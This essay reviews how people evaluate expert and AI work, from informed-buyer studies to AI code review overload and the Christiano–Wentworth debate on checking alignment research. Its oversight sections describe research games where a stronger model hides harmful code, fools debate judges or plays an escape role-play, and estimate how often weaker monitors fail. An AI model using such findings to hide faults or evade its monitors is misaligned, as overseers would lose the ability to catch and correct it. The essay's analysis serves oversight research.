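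His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 this was esoteric for ordinary people, who could only have guessed whether it was true. On the day, anyone in the street in Santa Fe will know the answer. This is why a track record can reveal expertise to a novice who couldn't judge the predictions when the expert made them. A good record is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands.

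Goldman extends the argument to repairs, since a novice can watch a treatment being applied and see the system work again. But while the statement "this repair will get the car running" becomes exoteric when the engine starts, "nothing cheaper would have got it running" remains esoteric. A mechanic who replaces every engine can therefore have a perfect record on the first statement even if many of the cars needed only a cheaper repair.

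A footnote in the paper separates two reasons why a statement can be esoteric. The novice may not understand its words, or she may understand them but be unable to tell whether it is true. Language models are very good at removing the first obstacle. A patient can paste in a scan report and get a plain explanation within seconds. She then understands the claim that the lump is harmless but is no better able to tell whether it is true, although she may feel that she is.

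### Buyers who know as much as the expert

If experts can mistreat buyers because buyers know less, buyers with the same training as the expert should get better treatment or pay less. Economists have tested this by comparing customers who are doctors, pharmacists or estate agents with other customers.

In his 1997 paper on fraudulent experts, Emons cites a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. This fits the theory, but doctors may also be healthier than average or more afraid of surgery.

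*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) made a closer comparison, between mothers who were doctors and similar mothers who were not. The doctor mothers were almost 10 per cent less likely to have a caesarean section, and only about a quarter of the difference came from their choice of hospital or obstetrician. Financial incentives strongly affected whether other mothers had a caesarean, but had little effect on whether doctor mothers did. The doctor mothers also had better health outcomes, so they do not seem to have missed operations they needed. The study can't show whether they questioned their obstetricians' advice or whether the obstetricians were more careful with a colleague.

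In *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021) found a much smaller advantage for knowledgeable patients. They compared how often doctors and other patients in the American military's health system received care that guidelines recommend and avoided care that guidelines discourage. The doctors did only slightly better, and not on every measure. One possible reason is that many military doctors earn a salary, so there is less overtreatment for a knowledgeable patient to prevent. Another is that doctors who are ill may defer to the specialist as other patients do, particularly outside their own field.

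Knowledge had a clearer effect on shopping. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) found that pharmacists bought the national brand of headache remedy only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the average shopper. Chefs were 12 percentage points less likely to buy national brands of staples such as salt and sugar. But for most other food and drink, lack of information explained much less of what people paid for brands. Shoppers can taste the difference between two colas, so a chef's training gives less of an advantage.

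Estate agents are experts whose own sales can be compared with their clients'. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) examined almost 100,000 house sales near Chicago and found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more than comparable homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, the extra 3.7 per cent is $11,100, but an agent who personally keeps 1.5 per cent of the price would earn only about $167 of that by waiting for a better offer for a client. The difference therefore reflects how agents are paid as well as what clients don't know.

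Knowledge seems to help a buyer most when she needs a single fact that she can act on alone, such as that two tablets contain the same drug. It helps less when she has to argue with a specialist about her own case. A developer who hires doctors to rate medical answers should therefore not assume that their training lets them check every attribute. However, specialists may have an advantage as raters that they lack as patients. An obstetrician usually knows when her patient is a doctor. If a model can't distinguish specialists from other raters, it can't give careful answers only to them, so a small number of specialists could improve its answers to everyone.

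### More work than people can read

An evaluator can also lose the ability to judge an attribute because she runs out of time. If reviewers have *T* hours between them, *N* pieces of work arrive, and a proper check takes *c* hours, they can check at most a share

*T* / (*N* × *c*)

of the work. AI makes *N* larger, and it may also raise *c* by producing longer and more difficult work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows this process at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Staff could use AI tools without limit. By the tenth month, the company was close to that goal, and it attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

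The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **A written comment from a human reviewer** | 39% | 21% |
| **An automated AI review** | 19% | 84% |

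The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. If the percentages and the volume figures start from the same period, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving pull requests without comment.

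An attribute's class can change with the time a reviewer has, even if her skill stays the same. Suppose it takes twenty minutes to notice that a design is clumsy. The clumsiness is a search attribute for a reviewer with twenty minutes to spare, but may be a credence attribute for the same reviewer when she has only two.

The evidence on quality is more reassuring. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. AI-written pull requests received about 9 per cent more human comments than others and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size, so reviewers were apparently not approving AI code more readily than human code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. A company reverses a change when somebody notices a problem, so the reversal rate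 captures faults that behave like experience attributes. It mostly misses code that works today but will be hard to repair in three years.

Open-source AI research shows a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Pull requests with traces of AI authorship were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to have had a formal review by another person. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. The review rate for a group the paper calls "fleet operators" fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

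Some companies have a policy against human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

Checking outputs less can be sensible as models improve. Suppose a check costs $50 and finds every defect, and an undetected defect costs $1,000. If one output in ten has a defect, a check prevents $100 in losses on average, so it is worth running. If better models reduce defects to one output in fifty, a check prevents only $20 in losses on average, so a sensible evaluator stops checking. Her average cost per output falls from $50 to $20. But she no longer finds the remaining defects before she uses the work. If use doesn't reveal them either, they have become credence attributes for her because the model improved.

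### What a check costs

AI may not be worth using if its output costs too much to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, counts checking among the costs of delegating a task, along with negotiation and monitoring. It draws on transaction-cost economics, which explains why firms do some work themselves instead of buying it from others. The paper argues that in high-stakes work, a person can cost less than an AI agent once monitoring and assurance are included.

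Suppose a person charges 50 for a report that costs another 10 to check, and an AI agent charges 5 for one that costs another 70 to check. The agent's report costs 75 in total, compared with 60 for the person's. The person's report would still be cheaper if the agent charged nothing, but the agent's would be cheaper if checking it cost half as much.

Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of span of control, the number of people one manager can effectively supervise. For AI, they ask how many agents an expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many errors. They give no general number because the answer depends on the field, the complexity of the task and how much an error matters. An expert might reasonably supervise fifty agents that reformat files, but only one that plans a clinical trial.

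AI can make outputs easier to evaluate by helping to check them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to write criticisms of code. For naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. It also identified hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated as flawless. But the critic invented some faults. People working with it found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

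Those models are now old. The newer experiment on claims about COVID-19 suggests that debate helps modestly on contested questions. Companies have moved faster than the research, and He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers.

Like a debater, a critic can point to a fault that the evaluator can then confirm. But if the critic reports no faults in a piece of code, either the code is sound or the critic missed something, and a programmer can't tell which without reviewing it herself.

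### When the system is more capable than its overseer

Assistance may become less useful as the systems under review improve. Engels and colleagues used four games to estimate how often a weaker system can oversee a stronger one. In each game, one model, the guard, tries to stop another, Houdini, from getting past it. In the first, Houdini hides a harmful function in a program and the guard inspects the code. In the second, the guard judges a debate. The third is the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a killer among them, and the fourth is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

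The team played different models against each other and gave each one an Elo rating in each role. If Houdini's rating is *D* points higher than the guard's, the guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

At equal ratings the guard wins half the time, and at 400 points behind it wins about 9 per cent of the time.

A gap in general ability doesn't always produce an equal gap in skill at a particular game. In debates on one set of questions, more capable judges chose correctly more often, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In the game with hidden code, greater ability helped Houdini more than the guard. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate of oversight was about half for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for hidden code and 9.4 per cent for the escape role-play. All four rates fell further for stronger systems.

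These estimates deserve some caution. The 10 per cent figure seems to depend on extending the fitted trends, because even the strongest models hardly beat the weakest guards more than half the time in the hidden-code game. More capable models won that game more often because their altered programs worked, not because they hid the harmful function better. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o, and nobody knows whether the trends hold for current models.

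The paper also examines oversight in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage. Suppose that the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, that skill at both catching and hiding faults rises point for point with general ability, and that catching a fault is easier than hiding one, which gives the overseer a 400-point advantage. The formula then gives these results.

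| Stages | Ability gap at each stage | Success at each stage | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| **2** | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| **4** | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| **8** | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four stages work better than one, though they still fail two times in three. Without the head start, a single stage succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, and adding stages lowers that rate. Overseeing very capable systems in this way therefore depends heavily on how much easier it is to find a fault than to hide one.

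### Christiano and Wentworth

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether people can tell good alignment research from bad. Many of them hope to hand part of this research to AI, which works only if people can judge its quality.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal for debate, expects that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. The number that o3-mini failed to factor is a clear example, because finding its factors by hand takes far longer than multiplying them to check. If most research is like this, people can supervise AI systems that are better researchers than they are.

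In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth identifies this as the main source of his disagreements with Christiano. He believes that buyers often don't know what to check. If he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as the keyboard or the carpet, he would usually expect to find flaws that make his life worse and he would have paid to remove. He didn't notice them when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. In a reply to a commenter, he describes getting a sore neck at his desk and taking some time to work out that the angle of his screen was the cause.

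Wentworth had applied the argument to AI a year earlier, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). The post begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. A better expert can't help, because the client doesn't understand what she is asking for. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position.

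Her ignorance causes problems at each step. She may misunderstand a correct answer. She can't choose a good expert, because recognising one takes some expertise. For the same reason, a rater who can't recognise good alignment research can't train a model to produce it. She also doesn't notice when the work fails, so she can't correct it by trial and error. Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. Inspection of the model's internals shows that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The person's boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive them, so trusts the answer. The inspection is accurate, but nobody has asked whether the answer has anything to do with the plan.

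He proposes that the client learn more about the subject. He thinks partial knowledge usually helps, so not every supervisor would need to become a leading researcher. Better software could also prevent some misunderstandings, but its designers would need to know which ones to expect.

### Replies to Wentworth

Several commenters on the 2024 post objected that Christiano claims checking is easier than producing, while Wentworth's examples show only that checking is hard. One, who shares much of Christiano's view, wrote that a refrigerator's hidden flaws don't matter to the argument unless building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. Another pointed out that he can tell whether a chair is comfortable or a bottle is watertight, though he can't make either.

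These replies are right that checking is easier than producing, but an evaluator also needs enough time to check. Suppose a piece of research takes 1,000 hours to produce and 100 to check, and she has 10. Checking is ten times easier than producing, but she still can't do it. AI may reduce the production time to almost nothing without changing how long checking takes or how much time she has, which is roughly what happened to the company's code reviewers.

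A reviewer of the 2023 post raised a different objection. If checking ideas were no easier than inventing them, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and good ideas would have no advantage over bad ones in public debate. The reviewer doubts that the world is like this, but accepts that an AI could be deceptive and that an explanation method which works on testable questions might fail on alignment research, where people can't test it. The reviewer expects some benefit from handing research over to AI, provided that people proceed one step at a time with strong safeguards.

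Others accused Wentworth of showing only that some properties are hard to check, then concluding that most important ones are. He answered that one such property is enough if people's survival depends on it, and gave strategic deception and whether a system builds another AI as possible examples. His critics replied that deception takes many forms, some of them detectable, and that developers can learn from the forms they catch. The two sides disagree about how much can be learned about undetected forms from the detected ones. This disagreement matters less for ordinary products, where a few undetected flaws are tolerable.

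Part of the dispute disappears when the attributes are separated. Christiano's defenders mostly choose search attributes as examples, such as whether a chair is comfortable, while Wentworth mostly chooses attributes close to credence attributes, such as whether a cheaper design would have spared the buyer a sore neck. One commenter described both kinds in his own job. He can review a colleague's finished feature much faster than he could write it, but often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the plan for the whole project.

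*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* proposes a way to use this difference. The speaker is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and hopes the results will help automate the more conceptual research. The plan requires the testable research to produce tools that work on the untestable research, a step Wentworth would doubt.

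### Evidence that could favour either side

Existing results don't settle the question. McAleese and colleagues' critic found errors that people had missed but could confirm once it pointed them out, as Christiano would expect. In the two tests of AI-written research, reviewers who had spent months on the same questions gave clear reasons to reject the papers, but nobody tested whether a reader without that background would have found the same faults, which is what matters for Wentworth's argument.

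A direct test would use faults that evaluators have not been told to expect. Specialists could plant many kinds of fault in fifty research reports, and researchers from a neighbouring field could review them with the help of AI critics for one hour, ten hours or a hundred. If the reviewers found nearly all the faults in much less time than the research had taken, that would favour Christiano's view. If they kept missing the same kinds of fault however long they spent, that would favour Wentworth's, because more time doesn't help someone who is asking the wrong questions.

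Software companies could collect similar evidence from real work by choosing at random some changes that no human had reviewed and paying experts to examine each for a day. If the experts found few serious faults, that would suggest that automated review and ordinary use catch most of them. Many faults in code that nobody had complained about would resemble the hidden flaws that Wentworth expects to find in his refrigerator. He accepts that his view can be tested this way, but says the tests are expensive because each object needs a thorough investigation.

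His remedy can be tested separately. If the client's ignorance is the main obstacle, teaching evaluators about the subject should improve their judgements more than giving them a better AI critic. Researchers could randomly assign evaluators to a month of training, a stronger critic, both or neither, and compare how many faults each group finds. The evidence from the studies of informed buyers is mixed. Pharmacists used their knowledge well when shopping, but doctors in the military health system, who had far more than a month of training, received only slightly better care than other patients.
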